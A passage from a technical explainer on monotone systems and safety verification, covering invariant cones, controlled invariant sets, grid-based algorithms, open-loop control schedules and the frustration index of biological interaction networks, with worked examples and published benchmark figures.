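| 4 | 352 | 276 | 70 | 6 |
| 5 | 331 | 284 | 42 | 5 |
| 8 | 456 | 421 | not attempted | 35 |
| 17 | 450 | 436 | not attempted | 14 |

With two variables, about two thirds of the pairs have a common cone, but with five only about 13% do. So when there are many variables, each matrix passing the eigenvalue test on its own is weak evidence of a common cone. Real systems are not random, however, and their structure may make a common cone more or less likely.

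A search that ignores harm may also return an unsuitable cone. Mejstrik and Protasov prove that matrices with a common cone but no common invariant subspace have a smallest and a largest common cone, apart from reversals. The smallest cone has the largest dual cone, so a linear harm that isn't monotone under it or its reverse isn't monotone under any other cone that the matrices preserve. The largest cone allows the tightest dominating states, but fewer harms are monotone under it. In tests, their algorithm found the smallest cone exactly for 87% of about 7,000 pairs of 3 × 3 matrices of zeros and ones.

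If the analyst also designs the controller, the search can adjust both the cone and the controller. *K-monotonicity and feedback synthesis for incrementally stable networks* (2022) shows that the wrong cone can make the design problem infeasible even when some controller would make the system stable and monotone. Its algorithm measures how far the current design is from satisfying the conditions, then makes small changes to the cone and the controller to reduce that distance.

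### Quadratic cones

A *quadratic cone* has a round cross-section and does not need thousands of edges. Let S be a symmetric matrix with one positive eigenvalue and all others negative, and let e be an eigenvector for the positive one. The cone contains every v with ⟨Sv, v⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨v, e⟩ ≥ 0. For n variables, S has only n(n + 1)/2 independent entries, or 55 for ten variables.

A linear system preserves the order from this cone exactly when some number μ makes

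SA + AᵀS + μS

positive semidefinite, which means that it has no negative eigenvalues. Huang and colleagues state this condition for time running backwards. For a given S, checking it at one Jacobian is a search over a single number. They also show that the dual cone consists of the vectors Sv with v in K. A harm gradient g is therefore in the dual cone exactly when S⁻¹g is in K.

Cones can also have both flat and round parts. Huang and colleagues give a five-variable system in which x₃ sometimes raises and sometimes lowers the growth rate of x₁, so no orthant order works. In the order defined by their cone, a move up can change x₃ only if it raises x₅ by at least as much. Each unit of x₅ adds 3 to the growth rate of x₁, while a unit of x₃ changes it by less than 3 in either direction, so a move up never lowers the growth rate of x₁.

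### Cones that change with the state

In *Differentially positive systems* (2014), Forni and Sepulchre let the upward directions vary by state, using a *cone field* that assigns a cone K(x) to each state x. A system is *differentially positive* if a small difference that starts in the cone at one state stays in the cones along the trajectory. For systems with outputs, the definition also requires upward changes in the state to cause upward changes in the output. If the output is harm, this requirement is premise 2, with the gradient of harm at x in the dual of K(x).

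If the cone is the same everywhere and the states form an ordinary vector space, differential positivity implies monotonicity, as *Differential analysis of nonlinear systems* (2014) explains. A damped pendulum shows how the shape of the state space matters. Let θ be its angle and ω its angular velocity, with

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −sin θ − kω + u,

where k is the damping and u the applied torque. The derivative of the second rate with respect to θ is −cos θ, which changes sign, so no orthant order works. *Almost sure convergence of differentially positive systems on a globally orderable manifold* (2024) gives the cone of directions in which neither θ nor θ + ω falls, for k ≥ 2. Its edges are (0, 1) and (1, −1). The boundary test always holds at (0, 1), and at (1, −1) it requires k ≥ 1 + cos θ, which holds at every angle if k is at least 2.

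If θ counts full turns, this is an ordinary partial order. A simulation that starts from a dominating state and uses the highest torque then gives an upper bound on how far the pendulum has turned, but not on its speed ω, because ω falls along the edge (1, −1). If angles that differ by a full turn count as the same, moving upward can lead back to the starting point. Two different angles would then each rank below the other, so there is no partial order and no dominating state.

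More generally, one can rank x at or below y if some path from x to y always moves in an upward direction. A differentially positive flow maps each upward path to another upward path, so it preserves this ranking. The ranking is a partial order if no upward path returns to its start. The argument from a dominating state then works as before if harm never falls in an upward direction.

Testing a cone field is harder than testing a fixed cone, because the analyst has to compare different cones along every trajectory. *Differential Positivity on Compact Sets* (2015) limits the requirement to a bounded region and gives conditions under which a particular construction yields a valid cone field. Cone fields have no counterpart to the linear-time labelling test.

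Differential positivity can also hold when no useful order exists. A frictionless oscillator, with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁, has eigenvalues ±i, so it preserves no fixed proper cone. *Differential analysis of nonlinear systems* shows that it is differentially positive with respect to a cone that rotates with the flow. This helps explain why the system cycles. But following the upward directions around a cycle leads back to the start, so this cone field can't identify a worst starting state.

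## Verification and control when the order holds

The earlier sections treated inputs as things to guard against. Often an operator can also choose some of the inputs, for example by treating water or applying brakes. She wants to know from which states she can keep harm at or below a limit H indefinitely. We call the inputs she chooses *controls* and all other inputs *disturbances*.

If harm is monotone, the states with harm at most H form a lower set S. A system in S may still be unable to stay there, because every available control may lead out of S at the next step. A set K inside S is *controlled invariant* if, at each state in K, some control keeps the next state in K under every possible disturbance. If the system starts in K, its operator can keep it there forever. Any union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, so there is a largest one, K*. It contains every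 state from which the operator can keep harm at or below H forever.

Let F(x, u, d) be the next state after x under control u and disturbance d. Saoud and Arcak prove that if F preserves order in x for each fixed u and d, then K* is also a lower set.

1. Take a state x in K* and any state y ≤ x. Some control u keeps F(x, u, d) in K* for every d.
2. Use the same control at y. Then F(y, u, d) ≤ F(x, u, d), so the next state lies at or below a member of K*.
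3. The set of all states at or below members of K* is therefore controlled invariant. It lies inside S because S is a lower set. Since K* is the largest such set, it already contains all of these states.

Suppose the town on the three-site watercourse moves its intake to the middle site and tolerates at most 4 kg there. As before, half of the upstream amount flows to the middle each day, and half of the middle amount flows on. A treatment unit can remove up to 1 kg per day from the middle site. With 12 kg upstream and none in the middle, the intake is clean today but will hold at least 5 kg tomorrow, whatever the operator does. K* consists of the states with at most 4 kg in the middle and at most 10 kg at the upstream and middle sites together, so the cap on the total is derived here, not assumed.

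K* can be computed iteratively, starting with K₀ = S. Each Kᵢ₊₁ consists of the states in Kᵢ from which some control keeps the next state in Kᵢ under every disturbance. By the same argument as above, every Kᵢ is a lower set. In the example, the first round removes all states with more than 10 kg at the two sites, and the second changes nothing. On a finite grid, the sets stop shrinking after finitely many rounds, and the last one is K*. With continuous amounts, the process may never end, and stopping early is unsafe because the current set can still contain states from which no control can guarantee that the system stays in S.

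### Which states and inputs to test

To check that a closed lower set is controlled invariant, the analyst only has to test its maximal states, because a control that works at x also works at every state below x. In whole kilograms, K* in the example has 45 states but only five maximal ones: (10, 0), (9, 1), (8, 2), (7, 3) and (6, 4). The analyst rounds fractions up because the grid must never understate the next state. From (9, 1), for example, full treatment leads to (4.5, 4), which rounds up to (5, 4), still in K*.

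Saoud and Arcak also show when the analyst can skip most of the inputs. If a higher disturbance never leads to a lower next state, the analyst needs to test only the largest disturbances. If the same holds for controls, only the smallest controls need testing. Controls are ordered by their effect on the state, so full treatment is the smallest control here. With ten control settings and 20 disturbance levels, the number of tests per state falls from 200 to one if there is a single smallest control and a single largest disturbance.

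These shortcuts fail for inputs with no single worst setting, such as the earlier pump between two sites. If the operator controls the pump, leaving out some settings can only make the calculated set too small, but if the pump is a disturbance, leaving out settings can make the set too large and the certificate wrong. Sonmez and colleagues similarly warn that replacing the full range of a continuous disturbance with its extremes requires an order property such as the one above.

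When a single control is the smallest, it is the best choice at every state, so K* is the set of states from which permanent full treatment works. The calculation is still useful because it also shows when less treatment is enough.

### A table of column heights

An earlier *lazy* algorithm, by Saoud, Ivanova and Girard (2019), stores only the maximal states of the current set. It tests each one and deletes it if no control keeps the next state in the set. It then adds the states one grid step lower in each variable, unless they already lie below another maximal state. With N levels for each of d variables, the set can have on the order of Nᵈ⁻¹ maximal states. Each test may have to compare a next state with the whole list, so one pass can take about N²⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ comparisons for each combination of control and disturbance. The list also changes during the pass, which makes it hard to divide the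 work among processors.

In 2026, Sonmez and colleagues replaced the list with a table. In any column of the grid, the members of a lower set run without gaps from the bottom up to some height, so one number per column describes the whole set. If the grid in the watercourse example allows up to 20 kg upstream, the table has five columns:

| Amount in the middle (kg) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
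| Highest upstream amount in S | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Highest upstream amount after one round | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The algorithm finds each new height by binary search. In the first column, 10 kg passes the test, so it tries 15, then 12, then 11. All three fail, so the height is 10. Binary search works here because if a state passes, every state below it in the column also passes. Checking whether a next state is in the set takes one table lookup, and a graphics processor can update all columns in parallel.

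One round takes about Nᵈ⁻¹ log N tests for each combination of control and disturbance. For three variables with 1,000 levels each, that is roughly 10⁷ tests, compared with 10¹² for the lazy method in the worst case.

Sonmez and colleagues ran their tests on an AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D processor and an NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics card with 32 GB of memory. Their benchmarks were cruise control, with the order described in the previous section, and the two parts of a left turn across traffic. The original lazy method took 1 to 5.5 minutes on grids of 10⁶ cells and exceeded the 20-minute limit on every grid of 10⁹ cells. They therefore also tested an improved version that uses the height table but still processes maximal states one at a time.

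| Benchmark | Improved lazy method, 10⁹ cells | Column heights, 10⁹ cells | Column heights, largest grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control, 3 variables | 126 s | 17 ms | 7.9 s (10¹⁴ cells) |
| Turn before the oncoming car, 3 variables | 341 s | 42 ms | 70 s (10¹⁴ cells) |
| Wait for the oncoming car, 3 variables | 185 s | 26 ms | 19 s (10¹⁴ cells) |
| Cruise control, 5 variables | 410 s | 143 ms | 4.9 s (10¹¹ cells) |

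The runs of under 50 ms on 10⁹ cells and under two minutes on 10¹⁴ cells are for three variables. The new method's times include calculating the next states, while the lazy methods' times exclude the 0.4 to 1.2 seconds, at 10⁹ cells, needed to prepare a table of them in advance. This slightly favours the lazy methods. But some of the speedup comes from parallel hardware that a sequential method can't use. For cruise control with 10⁶ cells, the height table alone cut the time from 63 seconds to 0.1 seconds, and the parallel search cut it further to 3 milliseconds.

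Memory is the main constraint. Seven variables with 100 levels each would need 10¹² table entries, or a terabyte at one byte per entry. If the set has few maximal states (a box has only one), a list of those states can take much less space.

Saoud and Arcak collect some states that they have shown to be safe and others that inevitably lead out of S, which avoids storing a full grid. Every state below a safe one is also safe, and every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe, so classifying one state also classifies many others. The search stops when the gap between the two collections is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

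### Proving that no controller exists

If a search on a simplified model finds no controller, the reason may be that the model is too pessimistic. Saoud and colleagues address this with a *complete abstraction pair*, two simplified models on the same grid. The upper model treats every state in a cell as if it were at the cell's top corner, and the lower model uses the bottom corner. Both assume the largest disturbances.

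A controller that works in the upper model can be adapted to the real system, because the real state is never higher than the upper model's. If no controller works in the lower model, none works in the real system, because the real state is never lower than the lower model's. The comparison is inconclusive only when a controller exists for the lower model but not for the upper one.

A finer grid narrows this gap. Let ηⱼ be the cell width in variable j, let αᵢⱼ be an upper bound on how fast the next value of variable i rises with variable j, and let εᵢ be any error of at least Σⱼ αᵢⱼηⱼ. If the upper model has no controller, neither does a version of the real system in which each next value may be off by up to εᵢ and the specification is stricter by ηᵢ. The original system may still have a controller, but any such controller has little room for error.

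Saoud and colleagues applied this to a car that must not hit the car in front or exceed 15 metres per second. On a grid of 20 × 14 cells, the safe regions of the two models differed visibly. The researchers then set a maximum error of 0.5 metres in the gap and 0.5 metres per second in the speed. A grid of 280 × 60 cells, each 0.25 wide in both variables, was fine enough to meet these limits, and the upper model's safe region almost matched the exact one. They also built both models from sampled data.

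The method works only for the lower-closed specifications defined in the first section. Saoud and colleagues list four kinds of goals that qualify when the target is a lower set: staying in it, reaching it, eventually remaining in it, and returning to it again and again. "The total falls below 5 kg at least once a week" qualifies, but "the total never falls below 2 kg" does not. *Symbolic Control Design for Monotone Systems with Directed Specifications* (Kim, Arcak and Seshia, 2017) develops methods for goals that favour one direction of the order.

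### Control without measurement

An operator may not need to measure the state after the start. *Safety Control of Positive Monotone Systems with Bounded Uncertainties* (Sadraddini and Belta, 2016) proves this for systems with non-negative variables, assuming that higher states and disturbances never lead to lower next states, that the disturbances have a largest value, and that the safe set is a lower set. The controls don't need to be ordered.

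The operator looks for a starting state x₀ and a finite schedule of controls that, under the largest disturbance, keeps the system safe and returns it to x₀ or below. She can then repeat the schedule forever. Any run that starts at or below x₀ stays at or below this worst-case run, and each cycle of the worst-case run starts no higher than the one before.

In one of their examples, the total x₁ + x₂ must never exceed 50. Under the largest disturbance, the next state is

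- (1.5x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.2, 0.2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.1) with control 1,
- (0.7x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.2, 0.1x₁ + 1.1x₂ + 0.1) with control 2.

Either control makes the state grow without limit if the operator uses it at every step. The shortest schedule that works has seven steps: 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2. It takes the state from (16.15, 33.85) to (16.15, 33.21).

A single reading of the total therefore gives the operator enough information to keep the system safe forever. If she knows only that the total is at most 23, she knows that the state lies below (23, 23). If she then enters the schedule at its sixth step, the worst case after seven steps is (22.63, 22.96), which is again below (23, 23), and the total never exceeds 48.5 on the way.

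A total reading of 50 is within the limit, but the operator cannot choose a safe first control from that reading alone. Control 1 takes (50, 0) to a total of 85.3, and control 2 takes (0, 50) to 60.3, both over the limit. Each start is safe if she uses the other control first, so she needs to know how the total is split.

For goals with a deadline, measuring the state after the start does not add to the starting states from which the goal can be guaranteed. Sadraddini and Belta (2017), in *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems*, prove this for goals that combine upper limits on non-negatively weighted sums using "and", "or", "until", "eventually" and "always", without negation. If a controller that measures the state works, it must also work when every disturbance takes its largest value. The operator can record the controls from that run and replay them. Under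 any other disturbances, the replayed controls keep the state at or below the recorded one, so the goal is still met. Measurement can still improve performance, for example by reducing delays in a traffic network.

Without a deadline, the result is slightly weaker. If some controller keeps the system in a bounded safe set, its worst-case run must eventually return close to an earlier state. If disturbances also affect every variable strongly enough, lowering the largest disturbance by a small ε can bring the later state below the earlier one. A repeating schedule therefore exists for slightly milder disturbances. The schedule may be too long to be practical, since the bound on its length grows like 1/εⁿ for n variables. With 12 variables, halving ε multiplies the bound by 4,096. Sadraddini and Belta (2016) describe this part as theoretical and preliminary.

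They nevertheless found a five-step schedule for a traffic network with 12 one-way roads and six junctions, in 79 seconds on a laptop. A grid with 100 levels per road would have 10²⁴ cells. The model preserves order only while traffic is free of congestion, so they chose a safe set in which full roads never hold up the traffic behind them.

The guarantee depends on the bound on the starting state, the bound on the disturbances and exact execution of the schedule. In the example that starts with a total of at most 23, a later total above 48.5 would show that at least one of these conditions had failed. A lower total wouldn't show that they all hold, because one variable could exceed its predicted bound while the other is far below its own. If an AI controller might depart from the schedule, the operator needs measurements again to know whether the schedule still works from the current state.

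### Two-sided limits and conflicting goals

Many systems have a lower limit as well as an upper one. Suppose the water level in a reservoir must stay between 4 and 6 metres. An open valve lowers it by 3 metres per day, and a closed valve raises it by 3 metres. The operator can respect the upper limit forever by keeping the valve open, and the lower limit forever by keeping it closed. But from any permitted level, either choice breaks one of the limits the next day. Calculating a safe set for each limit and taking the states that belong to both would therefore wrongly class every level from 4 to 6 metres as safe.

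If the same control is used across the whole range between a lower state a and an upper state b, checking the two endpoints is enough to show that every state in the range stays there. The next state from a under the smallest disturbance must be at least a, and the next state from b under the largest disturbance must be at most b. This test isn't enough if the operator needs different controls at different states.

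A controller can also satisfy a one-sided specification by doing nothing useful. If any controller can meet the safety goals of cruise control, then braking to a halt and staying there meets them too. A requirement to reach a destination is not lower-closed in that order, because a slower car may not arrive.

In the left-turn simulation, where the two phases need opposite orders, Sonmez and colleagues recalculate both safe sets when the speed of oncoming traffic changes. On 10¹⁰ cells, this takes about 77 milliseconds for the waiting set and 62 for the crossing set, which is fast enough for road use. But their controller only penalizes planned paths that leave the safe sets, so it has no formal safety guarantee. They suggest enforcing the set as a hard constraint or adding a backup controller that keeps the car inside it. Either remedy would still need a control that satisfies both phases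 whenever both apply.

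## Feedback: how often interaction networks remain monotone

The labelling test quickly shows whether a system preserves an orthant order. How often real systems pass depends on how often their effects conflict.

### Two ways to break the order

In a *negative feedback loop*, a rise in a variable sets off effects that push it back down, as in the testosterone model and the plant that discharges less when its pond is polluted. Such a loop has an odd number of negative links, so it fails the labelling test.

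An *incoherent feedforward path* breaks the order without any loop. One variable affects another by two routes, and the routes have opposite signs. Sontag, in *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part I)*, gives an example with four variables:

dx₁/dt = 0

dx₂/dt = x₁

dx₃/dt = x₁

dx₄/dt = x₄(k₃x₃ − k₂x₂).

Here x₁ raises x₄ through x₃ and lowers it through x₂. Let k₂ = 2 and k₃ = 1, and start with x₂ = x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 1. Then x₄ = e^(−x₁t²/2), and the lower start ends higher:

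| Time | x₄ if x₁ = 1 | x₄ if x₁ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

An analyst who knows that x₁ starts at 2 or below and simulates only from x₁ = 2 would report a worst case of 0.37 at time 1. The true worst case is 1, which occurs when x₁ starts at 0. Reversing the label of x₄ doesn't help, because raising x₃ alone still raises x₄. If k₂ = 1 and k₃ = 2, the higher starting value of x₁ leads to a higher x₄, so the signs alone don't determine which starting value is worse. If x₂ instead grows at the rate 1/(1 + x₁), both routes raise x₄, and a higher starting value of x₁ leads to a higher x₄ for all positive constants.

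Such conflicts are common in medicine and epidemiology. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (Sontag, 2025) describes chemotherapy that kills tumour cells but also damages the immune cells that attack the tumour. In an epidemic, a higher transmission rate speeds up infection but also uses up susceptible people sooner, so a fast outbreak can have fewer people infected on a given late date than a slow one. The peak of a simple SIR epidemic still rises with the transmission rate, so an analyst can find the worst peak by simulating the highest rate.

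Some networks have neither pattern and still fail to be monotone. *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* (Albert, DasGupta and colleagues, 2011) gives an example. In a simple case with two sources and two sites, the first source raises the pollutant at both sites, and the second raises it at one site and lowers it at the other. The network has no loop and only one route from each source to each site. But the worst case for one site has both sources high, while the worst case for the other has the first source high and the second low.

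In general, the interaction graph must be a *balanced signed graph*, in which every cycle, ignoring arrow directions, has an even number of negative links. This condition applies only to variables that can affect harm, directly or indirectly. If only one of the two sites can affect harm, the analyst can drop the other, and the remaining graph is balanced.

### The odds if signs were random

Consider a connected graph with n variables and m links, counting each linked pair once, and toss a fair coin for the sign of each link. There are 2ᵐ equally likely sign patterns. Each balanced pattern comes from a way of labelling the variables + or −, with positive links between equal labels and negative links between opposite ones. There are 2ⁿ labellings, and each pattern comes from exactly two of them, because reversing every label leaves the links unchanged. So 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns are balanced, and the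 probability of balance is

2ⁿ⁻¹ / 2ᵐ = 2^(−(m − n + 1)).

The exponent is the number of links left over after a spanning tree connects all the variables. A graph without cycles has no such links, so it is always balanced. A network with 10 variables and 20 links has 11 leftover links, so its probability of being balanced is 1 in 2,048.

Positive and negative links aren't equally common in real networks. If only 20% of links are negative, a triangle is balanced with probability 0.61 instead of 0.5. Even so, a large network is unlikely to be balanced. If it contains 20 triangles that share no links, the probability that all of them are balanced is only about 1 in 21,000.

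A large system with many cycles is therefore very unlikely to be balanced by chance. The two ponds are balanced because water carries pollutant from one to the other, so an exchange can only raise the amount in the receiving pond. An analyst who claims that a large system is monotone should be able to identify a similar mechanism.

### Counting the links that fail

The *frustration index* is the smallest number of links one must remove or flip to balance a signed graph. Removing and flipping give the same number because either change balances the graph when applied to the links that fail under the labelling with the fewest failures.

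The index can be much lower than the number of negative links. Iacono and Altafini (2010), in *Monotonicity, frustration, and ordered response*, describe a small network that controls cell division in yeast. It has ten negative links, but reversing three variables leaves only four, and no labelling leaves fewer. By contrast, when ten species all compete with each other, the best labelling puts five in each group. This satisfies the 25 links between the groups and leaves 20 of the 45 links failing.

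If all links are negative, finding the index means splitting the variables into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This is the MAX-CUT problem, which is NP-hard. *Algorithmic and Complexity Results for Decompositions of Biological Networks into Monotone Subsystems* adapts a well-known approximation algorithm for it. The algorithm assigns each variable a vector in a high-dimensional space, chooses the vectors to agree as closely as possible with the signs of the links, and then separates them with a random plane. On average, this satisfies at least 87.9% as many links as the best labelling.

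That guarantee is weak for a nearly balanced network. If the best labelling of 1,000 links leaves 10 failing, the algorithm could leave 130 failing and still be within its guarantee. In practice it often does much better, and the analyst can check its answer by counting unbalanced cycles that share no links. Each of these cycles requires a separate change, so their number is a lower bound on the index. In a model of 13 substances that divide the fruit-fly embryo into segments, *Algorithmic and Complexity Results for Decompositions of Biological Networks into Monotone Subsystems* finds three such cycles and a labelling that leaves 3 of 20 links failing, so the index is exactly 3.

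### Eight biological networks

Iacono and Altafini estimated the index for four networks of gene regulation, two of signalling inside cells and two of metabolism. They also shuffled the signs of each network's links, keeping the number of negative links the same, and estimated the index again. Where they could not find the exact value, the table gives their lower and upper bounds.

| Network | Links | Frustration index | Share of links | Average after shuffling |
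| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *E. coli* genes | 3,320 | 365–371 | 11% | 663 |
| Yeast genes | 1,082 | 41 | 4% | 117 |
| *B. subtilis* genes | 1,324 | 71 | 5% | 140 |
| *Corynebacterium* genes | 366 | 9 | 2% | about 17 (see below) |
| EGFR signalling | 852 | 183–193 | 21–23% | 150 |
| Toll-like receptor signalling | 2,204 | 401–468 | 18–21% | 385 |
| Yeast metabolism | 4,436 | 670–747 | 15–17% | 667 |
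| *E. coli* metabolism | 6,116 | 912–1,017 | 15–17% | 1,007 |

None of the eight networks is balanced. The gene networks are much closer to balance than their shuffled versions. The EGFR network, which transmits a growth signal, is further from balance.

The published average for *Corynebacterium* is 71.15, which can't be right because the same table gives 48 as the highest possible index for that network. The table also lists a standard deviation of 2.16 and a Z-score of 3.76, the number of standard deviations between the real index and the shuffled average. Together with the real index, these imply an average of about 17.1, so 71.15 is probably a misprint of 17.15. The other seven Z-scores match their averages, although their signs in the table are the opposite of those in the text.

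The Z-scores use the upper bounds. If the lower bound were used for yeast metabolism (670), the network would be about as frustrated as its shuffled versions (667), unless the algorithm also overestimates the index of the shuffled versions. The finding that gene networks are less frustrated than their shuffled versions doesn't depend on which bound is used, because their bounds are close together and far below the shuffled averages.

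The index is low partly because many regulators, including 71% of those in *E. coli*, either activate all their targets or repress all of them. If a regulator only represses, reversing its label makes all its outgoing links positive. The gene networks also have many variables with only one link, and these variables can't be part of any cycle. In *Corynebacterium*, they make up 264 of the 344 variables, and excluding their links raises the share of links that fail from 2% to about 9%.

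Sontag had earlier applied the approximation algorithm to the same yeast gene network and found that removing 43 links was enough. Random graphs with the same numbers of variables, links and negative signs required about 137 removals. Iacono and Altafini kept the real graph and shuffled only the signs, which gave an average of 117. The shape of the graph therefore explains only about 20 removals of the gap between 137 and 41, and the placement of the negative signs explains most of it. Sontag also switched 50 positive and 50 negative signs at random, which roughly doubled the number of removals to 88.

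Iacono and Altafini also looked at the average response to perturbations, using a model from the physics of magnets in which stronger interactions make variables respond more consistently. The signalling and metabolic networks reached a largely ordered response at weaker interactions than the gene networks did (about 0.45 against 0.71 on the model's scale, for one network of each type). Iacono and Altafini suggest that this partly makes up for these networks' higher frustration. An ordered average response doesn't help with a safety bound, because the bound has to cover the worst perturbation.

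### Missing detail

Iacono and Altafini suggest that gene networks avoid contradictory links because producing the wrong gene product is worse for a cell than a wrong signalling event. They also warn that the difference may come from how researchers draw the networks. In their gene networks, one link represents the whole process by which a regulator switches a gene on or off, whereas their signalling and metabolic networks include the individual chemical reactions.

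A single reaction can break balance. When the pollutant in the earlier example bound to a treatment agent, the two substances and their compound formed an unbalanced triangle. In the EGFR network, *Algorithmic and Complexity Results for Decompositions of Biological Networks into Monotone Subsystems* counts 196 unbalanced triangles that share no links, each within a single reaction. Its best labelling required 226 cuts, including seven links of ambiguous sign, so most of the frustration arises inside individual reactions. Shuffling the signs balances some of these triangles, which may explain why the real network is more frustrated than its shuffled versions.

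Using conserved totals as variables removed the triangle in the pollutant example, and it could also remove some of this frustration. The paper suggests doing this for the EGFR network but doesn't carry it out.

Signalling networks drawn as activating and inhibiting effects would allow a fairer comparison with gene networks. The best labellings that Albert and colleagues found are consistent with 87% of links in one such network, for the survival of certain white blood cells, and 59% in another, for nerve cells in the hippocampus. The figures for their two versions of the *E. coli* gene network are 80% and 86%. So a signalling network drawn this way can be about as consistent as a gene network, or much less so.

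These percentages are rough. Albert and colleagues report 92.6% for the yeast gene network, which leaves 80 links unsatisfied, about twice the true minimum of 41. Their figure of 44% for the metabolism of the worm *C. elegans* is too low, because random labels satisfy half of the links on average, so the best labelling of any network satisfies at least half.

The map is also missing links. Adding a link to a graph can never lower its frustration index, so 41 is only a lower bound for the complete yeast gene network, assuming the listed links and signs are correct. Iacono and Altafini note that the available maps listed a regulator for fewer than half of the genes, and that more complex organisms may be less monotone.

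### A missing link in tuberculosis bacteria

Ascensao, Datta and colleagues (2016), in *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus*, found an error in the published map of how tuberculosis bacteria switch on the gene *icl1* when they run short of oxygen. The signal acts through the gene *sigE*, and every link in the map from *sigE* to *icl1* was positive.

They proved that if such a system starts at rest and its input only rises, its output can't fall. For a monotone system, the argument is short:

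1. Because the system starts at rest and the input only rises, the state after a short time h is at or above the starting state.
2. Treat this later state as a second start. Its inputs are also at least as high at every moment, so its trajectory stays at or above the original one.
3. The second trajectory is the first one shifted by h. The state at time t + h is therefore at or above the state at time t, for every t.

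In the experiment, *sigE* activity rose throughout, but *icl1* peaked on day 3 and then declined, so the map lacked at least one negative effect. The researchers first suspected a regulator called ClgR, because *icl1* peaked higher and a day later in bacteria without it. But a model in which ClgR represses the pathway directly didn't fit all their measurements. They concluded that something changes the activity of the protein σB after the cell has made it, a step that a map of gene regulation leaves out.

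The same test can refute a claim of monotonicity in other systems, even if nobody knows the rate constants. It can't prove the claim, because a response that only rises could also come from conflicting routes if the positive one is stronger under the test conditions.

### Outside the cell

Comparable counts for other kinds of systems are scarce. Albert and colleagues include four social networks, but they treat every link as positive, so the frustration index would be zero. Researchers have studied balance in networks of friends and enemies, but the signs in those networks describe attitudes rather than effects on rates of change.

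Predators reduce their prey, and prey increase their predators, so each predator-prey pair is a negative feedback loop by itself. A food web with 50 feeding relationships therefore needs at least 50 cuts. The same reasoning applies to the two systems Sontag compares, lynx hunting hares and immune cells attacking a tumour.

Engineered controllers also add negative feedback loops, even when the uncontrolled system is monotone. A thermostat heats less when a room is warm, and a treatment plant removes more pollution when a river is dirty. For an AI controller, the analyst may not know the signs, so it is safer to treat its actions as inputs with fixed limits, as in the earlier pond example.

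### Cutting a link and bounding it

The analyst can treat other inconsistent links the same way. To cut a link from x₃ to x₁, she replaces x₃ in the equation for x₁ with an input u. If the remaining system is monotone and u has known limits, two simulations bound the state from above and below.

In the testosterone model mentioned earlier, the third substance suppresses the first. With simple constants, the model is

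dx₁/dt = 6/(1 + x₃) − x₁

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

dx₃/dt = x₂ − x₃.

Replacing x₃ in the first equation with u leaves a cooperative system in which a higher u lowers everything. For a constant u, all three variables settle at 6/(1 + u). The analyst can now bound their long-run levels:

1. An amount can't be negative, so u is at least 0, and the long-run levels are at most 6.
2. But u stands for x₃, so in the long run u is also at most 6. The levels are therefore at least 6/7, or about 0.86.
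3. Using 0.86 as the new lower limit on u reduces the upper limit to 3.23, which in turn raises the lower limit to 1.42.
4. The next round gives 2.48 and 1.72, and further rounds bring both limits to 2.

The repair loses no accuracy in the long run here, because the system does settle at 2. It also works if the feedback is delayed, since a delayed value of x₃ has the same long-run limits. *Algorithmic and Complexity Results for Decompositions of Biological Networks into Monotone Subsystems* cites a proof of this kind showing that, contrary to an earlier claim, the testosterone model can't keep oscillating, however long the delay.

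The bounds can be much looser if the feedback is stronger. Suppose the first term is 10/(1 + x₃²). The only equilibrium is still 2, and trajectories that start near it return to it. But the limits now stop improving at about 0.10 and 9.90, so the upper bound is nearly five times the equilibrium level. This happens because the cut discards the information that u follows x₃ closely. With a long enough delay in the loop, the levels would swing across almost this whole range, so no method that ignores timing could give a much better bound.

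Analysts can also use mixed-monotone decomposition functions to run an upper and a lower copy of the system together, with each copy supplying the other's negative effects.

Each cut replaces a link with an input, which needs a valid range. *Algorithmic and Complexity Results for Decompositions of Biological Networks into Monotone Subsystems* reports that the EGFR network initially needed 219 inputs, plus seven for the ambiguous links. Letting one input replace a variable in several equations reduced the total to 137. The cuts in the yeast gene network are more concentrated, since Sontag's 43 links involve only 65 of the 690 variables.

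The smallest set of cuts isn't always unique. In the fruit-fly network, one set of three cuts leaves two long feedback loops, while another leaves a single loop between two substances, which makes the system easier to analyse. For a safety bound, the best links to cut are those whose source varies little or has little effect, even if this means making more cuts.

### Near-monotone systems and safety proofs

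Sontag argues that natural systems may have evolved to be close to monotone, because contradictory links make their responses hard to predict. He also suggests that a network can be monotone in practice even if its full graph isn't balanced, because some links may be active only under certain conditions. In the example with four variables, if x₁ affects only x₃ in one environment and only x₂ in another, each environment has its own order, because x₁ and x₄ have equal labels in the first and opposite labels in the second. The analyst therefore needs a separate dominating state for each environment.

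Some statistical evidence links fewer negative feedback loops to more regular behaviour. Sontag, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of negative feedback loops on the dynamics of Boolean networks*, analysed more than six million networks of on–off variables and measured how many signs they had to change to remove every negative feedback loop. As this number rose, the networks tended to have fewer but longer repeating cycles.

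This measure counts only loops that follow the arrows, so it misses incoherent feedforward paths. Sontag's four-variable example has no negative feedback between variables and would score zero, yet the trajectory that starts lower ends higher. A tendency across millions of random networks also doesn't guarantee that any particular network follows it.

A proof of monotonicity depends on every sign that it uses. If each sign on a map has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all are correct is 82% for 20 links, 37% for 100 links, and about 1 in 50,000 for the 1,082 links in the yeast gene network. Some errors, such as those on links that can't affect harm, do no damage. But an error can matter even if the graph stays balanced. For example, if a variable has only one link and the analyst gets its sign wrong, an order still exists, but it gives that variable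 the wrong label, and the dominating state may be wrong.

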